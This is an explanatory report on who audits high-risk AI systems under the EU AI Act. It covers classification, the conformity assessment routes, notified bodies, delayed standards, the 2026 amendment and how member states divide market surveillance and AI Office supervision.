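# Who should audit high-risk AI systems, and what technical capacity the auditors need

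## What high-risk AI systems are and how their checks are organised

An audit of an AI system is an independent examination of the system or of the organisation that developed it. It can take place before the system goes on sale or at any time afterwards. Who should carry out these audits has become a practical question because laws now require checks on AI whose failure could injure people or unfairly deprive them of a job or a loan. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), in force since 1 August 2024, is the first comprehensive AI law in the world, according to *AI Act*, an overview page from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

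The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and places light duties or none on most AI systems. High-risk AI systems fall between these two groups and face the strictest rules of any systems the law permits. A company may sell such a system only if it meets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The conformity assessment is the procedure for establishing, before sale, that the system meets these requirements. Most of the work falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a hospital or a bank.

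### Two ways to become high-risk

One way an AI system can be high-risk is through EU product-safety law. Annex I of the Act lists existing product-safety laws, which cover toys, lifts, medical devices, cars, aircraft and much else. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party conformity assessment for that product.

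The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text published for comment in May, gives the example of an AI system that decides when a lift's doors close and whether something is in the way. The provider may have designed the system only to move people efficiently, but it is still a safety component because a malfunction could close the doors on someone. EU law on lifts already requires an outside assessor to check new lifts, so the system meets both conditions. Software that picks music for a connected toy is not a safety component, because it has no protective function and a malfunction would not hurt anyone.

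The Act defines "safety component" in two alternative ways, which require different evidence. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The provider largely controls whether a component meets this definition, because the intended purpose is the one stated in the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. Whether it meets this definition depends on how the system is built and how it can fail. The European Commission gives the example of household gas appliances. An AI system that tunes combustion to save fuel has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. A system that only learns the household's heating schedule is not, because the worst outcome of a failure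 is a cold room or a higher bill.

In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, tightened the wording. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs outside assessment solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer meets the third-party condition.

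The same amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I. The AI Act's own requirements apply directly only to products in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. For products in Section B, which include cars, aircraft and trains, the requirements must be written into each sector's own legislation. A camera system that stops a factory robot when a person steps too close can therefore still be high-risk, but its provider will find the detailed requirements in machinery law. The Commission must add them to that law in time to apply by 2 August 2028.

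The other way into the high-risk tier depends on what a system is used for, not on whether it is part of a product. Annex III lists these uses, in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services, policing, migration and justice. For example, software that sorts CVs for a recruiter cannot physically injure anyone, but it can shut people out of work for bad reasons they never learn.

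A listed use does not settle the matter in every case. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, a system escapes the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and fits one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
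- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

None of these exceptions covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate traits such as their work performance or reliability. A program that ranks job applicants comes very close to this, so its provider would have trouble claiming an exception. A provider that claims one must record its reasoning before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and give authorities the reasoning on request.

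On both routes, the provider classifies its own system and the authorities supervise that judgement. Under the general part of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider that markets a general-purpose assistant for every sort of task cannot keep it out of the high-risk tier just by excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service. The exclusion has to be clear and consistent across the instructions, the contracts and the advertising. The later checks still depend on the provider's initial classification, and the provider has the most to gain from a lenient one.

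### The chain of checks

The legislators took the AI Act's checks from EU product safety law, which since 2008 has used a common set of eight assessment procedures, called modules and labelled A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. Every other module, used alone or combined with another, involves an outside body at some stage of design or production. Lawmakers choose among the modules for each type of product according to its risk and complexity.

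Five kinds of organisation take part in checking high-risk AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) and *The AI Act* (Zenner, 2024) describe the work of the public authorities. The table shows this work alongside that of the provider and the assessor.

| Who | When | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Before and after sale | Classify, test and document its own system | Have the last word on the classification |
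| Notified body, usually a private company | Before sale, with later surveillance of the provider's quality system | Examine the provider's quality system and technical documentation; grant or refuse a certificate | Assess types of system outside its approval; order a system off the market |
| Notifying authority | Before the notified body starts work and throughout | Approve and monitor notified bodies; restrict, suspend or withdraw their approval | Assess AI systems itself |
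| National accreditation body | The same, if the state gives it this task | Assess and monitor the competence of notified bodies | Judge any AI system |
| Market surveillance authority | After sale | Demand documents, evaluate systems, impose fines, order correction or withdrawal | Clear systems for sale, apart from some for police, migration and asylum authorities |

The checks start with the provider. It sets up a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. It also tests the AI system and compiles the technical documentation, which describes the system, its data and its tests.

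The next step depends on the type of system. Under internal control, the provider does the conformity assessment without any outsider, so it is not an audit. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps: the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design and development process matches that documentation.

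When an outside assessor takes part, it is a notified body, which must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then keeps the quality management system under surveillance. For most Annex III uses, including CV-sorting, the Act prescribes internal control, in which the provider examines both alone.

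Notifying authorities and accreditation bodies decide whether an assessor is competent and independent enough for the job, and they can act if it later falls short. Because their approval concerns the assessor, it is only indirect evidence about any particular AI system, and it is only as reliable as their monitoring.

Market surveillance is the only stage that covers every high-risk system, whether or not an outsider examined it before sale. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, says it should not be confused with conformity assessment and calls the two "complementary and equally necessary". The market surveillance authority may be the first outside body to examine a CV-sorting program, possibly after thousands of people have applied for jobs through it. These authorities normally act after sale, but according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, they also act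 as the notified body before sale when a system that needs outside assessment is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. It also acts in place of the national market surveillance authority for certain systems built on those models.

### Procedures, documents and the model

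An auditor can examine the provider's procedures, the system's documents and the model itself. The provider of the CV-sorting program might report in its technical documentation that the program is equally accurate for men and women, and that the training CVs came from a staffing agency with the applicants' consent.

An audit of procedures would check whether the company has a rule for testing its products for bias, whether anyone is responsible for it and whether staff follow it. An audit of documents would check whether the file contains the legally required test report, whether the report covers the right groups and whether its figures match those elsewhere in the file. The provider could pass both audits even if its accuracy figure were wrong or somebody had actually copied the CVs from a website. To detect either problem, an auditor has to examine the model and its data directly. Statements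 like these, about a model's test results or the origin of its training data, are model-level claims.

Most of the dispute over AI audits concerns claims about the model itself. Product assessors have long experience of reviewing quality systems and technical files, and both of the Act's own procedures start with those reviews. The legislators, however, were worried about faults in the model. The preamble to the European Union's amendment lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Good procedures make these faults less likely and good documents make them easier to find, but an assessor that reads only the file has to take the provider's word on whether the model has them. How far an assessor can realistically go beyond the file, and at what cost, is much less settled.

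The provider may not know the answers either, because many companies build their systems on a model that another company trained and may simply pass on its claims about data and performance. The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This duty does not cover free and open-source tools and components, unless they are general-purpose AI models. When a company turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally supply documentation and access for testing, but it owes neither if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed in this way. An honest provider could then have no evidence to give an auditor.

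### When the rules apply

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems (the listed uses) and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (products). The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the July 2026 amendment delayed the first by sixteen months and the second by a year.

In the preamble, the legislators gave two main reasons for postponing the dates. The technical standards on how providers can comply and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. The legislators argued that keeping the old dates would have raised compliance costs without justification.

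Both the standards and the naming of national authorities have fallen behind schedule. The most important standards here are harmonised standards, because a system whose provider follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The European Parliament research note *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, traces their progress. The Commission asked the European standards organisations for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national authorities, only eight of the 27 Member States appeared on the Commission's list of national contact points.

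The only finished standard covers quality management systems, so it helps with the provider's procedures. The Annex III rules apply in a year, but providers and assessors still have no harmonised standard for judging a model's accuracy or the quality of its training data. The new dates are fixed in law and will not be extended automatically if the remaining standards are late again.

The Act will cover systems already on sale when the rules start to apply only if their design changes significantly after that date. If even one unit was lawfully sold before then, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. A CV-sorting program that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its provider makes no significant change to the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August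 2030, even if the design has not changed.

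## Deciding whether an outside assessor must check a system before sale

Article 43 of the AI Act determines whether anyone outside the company examines a high-risk AI system before it goes on sale. The outcome depends on which laws cover the system, what it is for and, for biometric systems, whether the provider has applied certain technical standards. A provider can find its route by answering four questions in order:

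1. Does the system belong to a product in Section B of Annex I, such as a car, an aircraft or, since July 2026, a machine? If so, Article 43 does not apply and the provider follows that sector's own law.
2. Does one of the product laws in Section A, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys, cover the system? If so, the provider follows the assessment procedure in that law, and the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements.
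3. Is the system meant for one of the biometric uses in Annex III, which are identifying people at a distance, sorting them into categories by bodily features, and recognising emotions? If so, the provider needs an outside assessor unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If it has, it may choose internal control.
4. Does the system have any other use listed in Annex III? If so, the provider uses internal control and no outsider takes part.

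Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission itself can adopt when suitable standards are missing. The fourth question covers the other seven areas in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that these include critical infrastructure, employment and education.

The European Union's July 2026 amendment clarified that the second question comes before the third and fourth. When a system falls under both a Section A product law and Annex III, the product law decides the procedure. For example, Annex III lists software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. That listing alone would mean internal control, but if the software is also a medical device, its maker will usually need a notified body. The outcome is less clear when the product law is more lenient. Emotion recognition normally falls under the biometric rules, but the radio equipment law lets the maker of a wireless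 device check much of the product itself.

Under Annex VII, the AI Act's own procedure for outside assessment, the notified body can test the system as well as read documents. It must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The notified body can test the system again during later surveillance. Whichever assessment route applies, a substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment.

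### Four systems and their routes

A CV-screening tool reaches the fourth question because employment is an Annex III area and no product law covers the tool. The provider may sell the tool once it has completed internal control. It could hire an auditor anyway, but the auditor's report would have no standing under Article 43. No notified body could certify the tool under the AI Act, because the July amendment lists the types of system for which notified bodies can obtain approval, and the only Annex III systems on the list are biometric.

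Suppose a large developer builds an exam-marking tool on its own general-purpose AI model. Education is another Annex III area, so this tool also goes through internal control. Because the same company made both the model and the tool, the AI Office supervises the tool after sale, but nobody outside the company has to examine it beforehand. The amendment did make the AI Office responsible for assessing the systems it supervises before they are sold, but only where Article 43 requires an outside assessor.

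In practice, that responsibility will mainly concern biometric systems, because the AI Office does not supervise systems related to Annex I products. If the same developer built an emotion-recognition tool for market research on its model and could not use internal control, it would have to apply to the Commission for an assessment. The amendment requires the Commission to entrust the assessment to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and which the developer pays directly.

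Software that looks for signs of disease in chest X-rays is a medical device, so its manufacturer can stop at the second question. EU law divides medical devices into classes from I (lowest risk) to III (highest), and software that informs a diagnosis is in class IIa or higher. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures open to each kind of product, and every route it shows for ordinary devices in class IIa and above involves a notified body. The manufacturer can have its quality management system and documentation assessed together, or choose a route that relies more on examining the product.

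Since the July amendment, whichever route the X-ray company chooses, the notified body must also assess the quality management system that the AI Act requires, use the testing powers in Annex VII to examine the documentation, and carry out surveillance afterwards. The company can add the AI Act's quality management rules to the system it already runs for medical-device law, so it does not need two sets of procedures.

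In the last example, a company wants to sell the police a system that searches recorded footage for a suspect's face. This is biometric identification, so its route depends on the third question. If the company has not fully applied the standards or common specifications, it needs an outside assessment. A company selling to a shopping centre could choose any notified body with the right approval, but for a system meant for the police, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The same authority may therefore approve the system before sale and inspect it later.

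The special rule for the police changes only who carries out an outside assessment and does not make one compulsory. A company that has fully applied standards covering all the requirements may still choose internal control when its customer is a police force.

### Why the biometric route depends on unfinished standards

No provider of a biometric system can yet use standards to qualify for internal control, because most of the standards do not exist. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply only after that publication.

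Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, has completed this process. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. It applies to organisations in any sector that provide AI systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026).

Following EN 18286 is not enough for the provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, to avoid an outside assessment. The condition for avoiding one, in Article 43, concerns the requirements for the AI system itself, which are in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. EN 18286 covers the quality management system, which is a provider obligation in Section 3.

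The standards for the system itself are still in draft. A list from Luxembourg's government quality portal, Portail Qualité, includes drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and the accuracy of computer vision. A face recognition system would need most of these.

CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure to get usable standards out sooner. Normally a draft goes through a public consultation, called the enquiry, and then a formal vote. Under the exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result in the enquiry can skip the vote. The organisations will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, so the first version could take legal effect while known objections to it remain unresolved.

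In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent. These standards will help determine whether anyone independent examines a face-recognition system before the police use it. Jacobs and colleagues note that people still dispute how far engineers can turn fundamental rights into technical requirements.

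If the standards are still incomplete on 2 December 2027, and the Commission has not adopted common specifications instead, every provider of a new high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessor. Assessors would then be busiest while they had no agreed European way to measure accuracy or bias. Once a full set of standards is in force, providers that follow it can return to internal control, so outside assessment of biometric systems could be temporary.

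Several product laws also let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards for the product. Jacobs and colleagues give toys, certain machines and certain boats as examples. Before the July amendment, it was unclear whether AI in such products counted as high-risk. On a literal reading it did not, because the manufacturer could avoid outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argued that it did, because the Act set conditions for using this exemption with high-risk AI, and those conditions would otherwise have had no purpose.

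The amended text supports their reading. Under it, such products can contain high-risk AI and the manufacturer still chooses the procedure, but to skip the notified body it must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Section 2 requirements. The amendment also does not require a manufacturer to choose outside assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI. These two rules are hard to reconcile while the AI standards are missing, so the safer reading for a toy company is that it needs a notified body until they arrive.

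### What the sector procedures leave out

Jacobs and his three co-authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, though their article includes a disclaimer that their views are not necessarily the organisation's. They built a table to show how much the sector procedures differ. The rows list 31 procedures or parts of procedures, including the eight standard modules with their variants and the special procedures for medical devices. The columns list the product categories under each law in Section A. A cross means that a manufacturer may use that procedure for that category, and numbers beside the crosses show which procedures are alternatives and which the manufacturer must combine. The table covers the legal texts as they stood before the July amendment, so it still lists machinery under Section A.

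Each of the eight modules in the table is available for at least some products. Module H1, which most resembles the AI Act's Annex VII, combines an audit of the manufacturer's quality system with an examination of the product's design. It appears only in the laws on lifts and cableways. Many of the alternatives do not require anyone to audit the quality management system. For example, a maker of household gas appliances can have a notified body examine a sample of the design and then verify the finished appliances. Under the old rules, if AI controlled the burner, nobody had to check how the company would handle an update or a pattern of unexpected failures.

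A single inspection may be good enough for a boiler without AI, because a valve that passes will behave much the same next year. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection is much less conclusive for AI. A system that keeps learning can get worse or more biased after sale, and an assessor may be unable to predict the behaviour of an opaque system from a limited set of tests. The assessor therefore also needs to know how the company monitors its system and responds to problems, and has to return later to check whether it does so.

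Their article also criticises the Commission's original proposal for the July amendment. The proposal would have added an audit of the quality management system but removed the rules on examining the AI system's documentation and testing the system. In sectors where assessors look only at the manufacturer's quality system, a notified body could then have approved a product without examining its AI. The final text avoids both problems by requiring the audit, the examination of the documentation and later surveillance. For products in Section A that go to a notified body, the legislators have closed the gap that the mapping study found.

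Machinery is treated differently because the same amendment removed it from Section A. Jacobs and colleagues' table shows that a machine manufacturer can choose an assessment route with no audit of its quality management system, even for the most hazardous machines. The Commission must add requirements to machinery law, including requirements for quality management, but the amendment does not require it to change the assessment procedures. A manufacturer could therefore have to run a quality management system that no outsider audits.

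The study is also weak on products that never reach Article 43. A safety component counts as high-risk under Annex I of the AI Act only if the product already needs outside assessment under its own law. Lawmakers mostly decided which products need it before anyone expected AI in them, so they judged the danger of the products without AI. If a manufacturer adds AI that makes a previously harmless product dangerous, the product law may still require no outside check. The AI is then not high-risk under this route, and the Act's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight do not apply to it. Germany's TÜV association, which represents testing companies, commented on the issue in 2021. Its members would gain from more outside assessment, but the problem is real, and the Act's preamble acknowledges that product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI.

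EU law exempts custom-made medical devices from outside assessment, except for implants in class III, the highest risk class. Suppose a company develops software for one patient's treatment, and a mistake could kill the patient. The software could belong to class III and still fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, because no third party has to check it. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably did not intend this, and they call for an urgent correction, which the July amendment did not make.

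Machinery law offers a partial remedy. It requires outside assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and for machines that contain them. This also makes the AI high-risk, because the machine now needs a third-party check, which is a condition for that classification. The move to Section B does not change this, since the AI Act's classification rule still applies there. But the remedy depends on the term "self-evolving", which fits a camera system that keeps adapting to the factory around it better than one whose developers trained it once and then fixed its parameters. The fixed system could miss a worker just as easily. Medical-device law has some similar provisions, but most of the other Section A laws do not.

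### Whether internal control is enough

For decisions about jobs, loans and education, the law relies on the provider to check its own system. The main advocates of this arrangement are the EU's legislators, who argued when they created the common modules in 2008 that a manufacturer is best placed to assess a product because it knows the design and production in detail. This argument has some force for AI. The company that built a CV-screening tool knows which data it rejected, which tests failed and what it changed as a result, and an assessor could take months to learn as much.

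The legislators also explained in the preamble to the AI Act that professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but that most Annex III systems pose different kinds of risk. Someone who knows how to test a lift may not know how to recognise discrimination in hiring. The legislators therefore limited outside assessment in Annex III to biometrics, at least for an initial phase.

An outside assessment also adds fees and delay, which are harder for a small company to bear than for a large one. In guidance cited by Jacobs and colleagues, the Commission advises lawmakers to choose the least burdensome procedure that suits the product and its hazards. The national arrangements for conformity assessment were already late when the legislators amended the Act. If every hiring, credit and education system had needed a certificate, there might have been too few assessors to issue them,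 and useful systems could have been delayed in the same queue as harmful ones.

Jacobs and colleagues accept the need to avoid excessive burdens, but they point out that under internal control the provider assesses its quality management system only once, with no outside assessor and no equivalent of the surveillance in Annex VII. A credit-scoring company can therefore have excellent monitoring procedures on the day it declares compliance and neglect them a year later. The Act still requires the company to monitor its system after sale, but no assessor checks that it does.

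The provider's knowledge can also be a reason against self-assessment. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, among others, for the point that providers control much of the evidence about their own systems, including the training data and the way they test. Burnat and Davidson, of the University of Bath, built a mathematical model of what a company would do in that position.

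In the model, a company chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much effort to put into preventing harm. Its customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and a regulator can impose a penalty only if evidence of harm turns up. More openness costs the company money and makes a penalty more likely, so it stops at the minimum it needs to make a sale. Its effort to prevent harm follows a simple rule:

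effort = (size of penalty ÷ cost of effort) × (exposure through the company's own openness and its customer's monitoring + exposure through independent audits)

Customers monitor suppliers less when switching is expensive, because evidence of a fault is of little use if they cannot leave. The supplier then has less reason to prevent harm, although its paperwork still meets the visible standard. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance".

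In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.60 if the company does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the company reduces it only to 0.37. Making it easier to change suppliers lowers it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. These figures come from values the researchers picked to illustrate the mechanism, not from estimates for real hiring or credit systems. The model does explain how a company can have an honest-looking file for a poorly controlled system without anyone lying.

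A defender of internal control can accept all of this and still oppose compulsory certificates. In the model, independent audits work because they make a penalty more likely, and an inspection after sale could do that too. Outside assessment before sale also has a weakness, since the provider usually chooses and pays the notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised this relationship, and Burnat and Davidson cite research showing that companies can capture their auditors. A certificate from an assessor too eager to please the provider could make things worse if it persuaded customers to stop looking for problems.

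Much therefore depends on whether inspections after sale can find the harm in time. A faulty machine usually leaves an injured person and a damaged object as evidence, but a rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection and cannot tell whether the tool treats women or older people worse in general. Few such people will complain, so an authority that waits for complaints may never learn of the problem. The case for an independent check before sale is therefore stronger for hiring, credit and education systems than for many of the products that already get one. The lack of qualified assessors is a good reason to introduce these checks gradually, but a weak reason to forgo them.

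Under Article 43, the Commission can extend some or all of the Annex VII procedure to the other Annex III uses without a new law from Parliament and the member states, though either can block the decision. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. This power lasts until August 2029 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states object. The Annex III rules start to apply in December 2027, so the Commission will have about twenty months of evidence on internal control before the first term ends. Most of that evidence will have to come from the authorities that inspect systems after sale.

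## Dividing supervision among sector regulators, central coordinators and the EU AI Office

Most of the authorities that inspect high-risk AI systems after sale are regulators that existed long before the AI Act. *Article 70* of the Act requires each member state to appoint at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves outside assessors. One body may do both jobs if it can do them independently and impartially, so a country can appoint a single authority or many.

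### The default rules

The European Commission's *Article 74* sets out which authorities supervise which AI systems. By default, the authority that already inspects a Section A product, such as a lift or a medical device, also supervises the AI in it. If the product law has its own procedure for dealing with unsafe products, and that procedure protects people as well as the AI Act's would, the authority uses it instead. Authorities for Section B products, such as cars and machines, work under their own sectors' laws.

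By default, financial supervisors oversee AI that banks, insurers and similar firms sell or use in direct connection with their financial services. The authority that supervises a bank's lending would therefore also inspect the credit-scoring model used for that lending. A different authority would be responsible if the same bank used AI to sort job applications, because that use is not directly connected to a financial service.

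States may depart from both defaults "in appropriate circumstances" if they make sure that the authorities coordinate. But the data protection authority, or another body that meets the same legal conditions of independence, must supervise AI for policing, migration, border control, justice and elections, including biometric systems used for those purposes. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI that EU institutions use.

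The remaining Annex III uses (critical infrastructure, education, employment and essential services outside finance) have no default supervisor, and neither do privately operated biometric systems. Few countries have a regulator responsible for examining how companies hire or how schools mark exams. Each government has to decide who supervises these systems, and national designs differ most on this point.

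If a country has several market surveillance authorities, one of them must serve as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other countries. In Germany, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*, the AI Office and foreign authorities contact the German authorities through one agency. Article 70 does not let the contact point overrule the other authorities, so it can forward a disputed case but cannot decide which authority must take it.

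### What equality bodies can ask for

A woman who suspects that a hiring tool rejected her because of her sex may well complain to an equality body, which knows discrimination law but probably employs nobody who can examine the tool. Article 77 of the AI Act is meant to help equality bodies, data protection authorities, ombudsmen and others that enforce fundamental rights. Originally, it let them demand the documentation that the Act requires for Annex III systems, and they only had to inform the market surveillance authority of the request.

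Under the July 2026 amendment, rights bodies now send their requests to the market surveillance authority, as the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows. The authority must give them access to what they need for their work and, where necessary, obtain it from the provider or deployer "without undue delay". The power now covers information as well as documentation, and is no longer limited to Annex III systems. If the documents are not enough to establish whether somebody broke the law, the rights body can still ask the authority to organise a technical test, in which the rights body must be closely involved.

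This gives providers one channel for requests under the Act. An equality body without engineers may also benefit, because inspectors who know the technical documentation can find the relevant parts faster. But the equality body now depends on an authority with its own priorities, and neither the handover of documents nor the test has a deadline in days. According to the amendment's preamble, rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly, so they lose the most in countries where those powers are weak.

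Governments have been quicker to name these bodies than to appoint the authorities they must go through. By June 2026 all 27 member states had named the bodies, according to a country-by-country tracker kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The tracker's entries add up to 213 bodies, from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

### Five national designs

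The table compares five countries. The entries for Spain, France, Ireland and Italy are current as of June 2026, and Germany's law came into force in July 2026.

| Country | Legal basis | Market surveillance | Contact point | Notifying authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Agency in place, wider law in draft | New AI agency, with sector authorities | The AI agency | Government directorate for AI (proposed) |
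| Germany | Law in force | Federal Network Agency, with other authorities | Federal Network Agency | Federal Network Agency |
| France | Draft law | Existing authorities | Directorate for competition and consumer affairs | Existing authorities |
| Ireland | Regulations of 2025 | 15 existing bodies | Enterprise minister, later a National AI Office | Two ministers and two regulators |
| Italy | Law in force | National Cybersecurity Agency, with financial supervisors | National Cybersecurity Agency | Agency for Digital Italy |

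Spain is the only one of the five to have created a new agency for the task, the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency, in 2023. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that, under the draft law, the agency would enforce most of the Act's bans, the transparency duties for all AI systems, and the rules for the first five areas of Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and essential services. Article 74 sets no default authority for most of these areas. The agency would therefore take on work that no regulator had before, while medical and product regulators would keep their existing work.

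Germany gave the central role to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which already regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways. Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026) reported that the government issued the law on 22 July 2026 and that it took effect a week later. The agency inspects AI systems, approves assessors and serves as the contact point, but other authorities share responsibility for inspections. It already knows how to investigate large companies and enforce technical rules, but it is new to judging whether a hiring tool discriminates.

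The French bill would widen the duties of existing authorities to include AI. The Directorate-General for Competition, Consumer Affairs and Fraud Control, part of the economy ministry, would be the coordinator and contact point. This is the least disruptive of the designs, since every authority keeps supervising the companies it already knows. It also leaves France most dependent on cooperation among authorities, because none of them works mainly on AI.

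Ireland divided supervision among 15 existing bodies. The government planned to open a National AI Office by 2 August 2026 to coordinate them and replace the enterprise minister as contact point. Unless that office also employed specialists whom the 15 bodies could borrow, even a small regulator would need its own staff who can test a model.

In Italy, the first EU country to pass a national law implementing the Act, the National Cybersecurity Agency inspects systems and the Agency for Digital Italy approves the assessors, so neither agency has to inspect a system whose assessor it approved. The central bank and the securities and insurance supervisors also have a role. Cybersecurity expertise helps inspectors check whether a system can resist attack, as the Act requires, but it helps much less with detecting unfair marking or hiring.

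Other countries centralise supervision further or divide it among more authorities. In Cyprus, the Commissioner of Communications inspects systems, approves assessors and acts as the contact point. Under a Dutch draft from April 2026, ten sector authorities would inspect systems and approve assessors in their own fields, and two of them, the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate, would coordinate the rest.

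Communications regulators are the most common choice for a central role. In the Future of Life Institute's tracker, at least ten countries have chosen or proposed one, or are expected to. Only Luxembourg has proposed its data protection authority as the main supervisor.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that the plans published shortly before the August 2025 deadline centralized the approval of assessors but divided the inspection of systems among several authorities. The laws passed since then still divide inspection, but some divide approval as well. Finland and Ireland each have four notifying authorities, the bodies that approve assessors, and Slovenia has five. A testing company that wants to assess several kinds of product may therefore deal with one office in Germany and several in Finland.

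### How many authorities there are

By the Future of Life Institute's count, nine of the 27 EU member states had appointed both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority as of 17 June 2026. Twelve had published a plan or appointed one of the two, and six had appointed neither. Germany's law has since raised the number with both to at least ten, which is still well under half more than a year after the deadline.

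Even some of those ten may not be ready, and appointing a supervisor in law does little for people with complaints if no office accepts them. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper article, reported on 6 August that Denmark had not yet appointed its national supervisor. The institute counts Denmark among the nine because a Danish law in force since August 2025 gives the task to three authorities. The two accounts may differ because the newspaper was writing about transparency rules that had only just begun to apply, and the law may not cover them.

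In spring 2026, the European Commission's official list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, included eight contact points, three of which still awaited a final national decision. It omitted Finland and Hungary, which had already appointed authorities, but included Latvia, whose plans were still at the stage of a report. The Commission can take legal action against states that fail to appoint anyone.

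CMS gave a much larger number, writing that the member states had complied with their duty to notify authorities and that there were "around 2,000" of them. That figure comes from the Commission's general lists of authorities that inspect products, not from a count of appointments under the AI Act. The lists cover 38 categories, while Section A of the Act's Annex I now contains only eleven product laws. Tobacco, crystal glass and textile labels are on the lists but have nothing to do with Annex I. The lists also include regional offices, such as an inspectorate in Madeira.

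Based on national plans, a few hundred market surveillance authorities across the EU is more plausible than 2,000. Ireland has 15, the Latvian report proposes 12 to 14 and the Dutch draft has ten. If each of the 27 member states had between ten and 15, the total would be between 270 and 405. This is only a rough guide, because Cyprus has just one and countries that leave product inspections to their regions could have many more. Even a few hundred authorities would be enough to make consistency difficult.

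### What the AI Office supervises

Some systems do not go to any national authority. The Commission is already the sole supervisor of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 75, as the European Union amended it in July 2026, the AI Office is also the sole supervisor of AI systems built on such a model if the same company, or another company in the same group, developed both. One authority can then trace a fault from the system back to the model. There are four exceptions, which stay with national authorities:

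- AI related to any product covered by Annex I;
- AI for critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply;
- AI that police or border authorities provide themselves, and AI that financial institutions provide in connection with their services;
- AI for the administration of justice.

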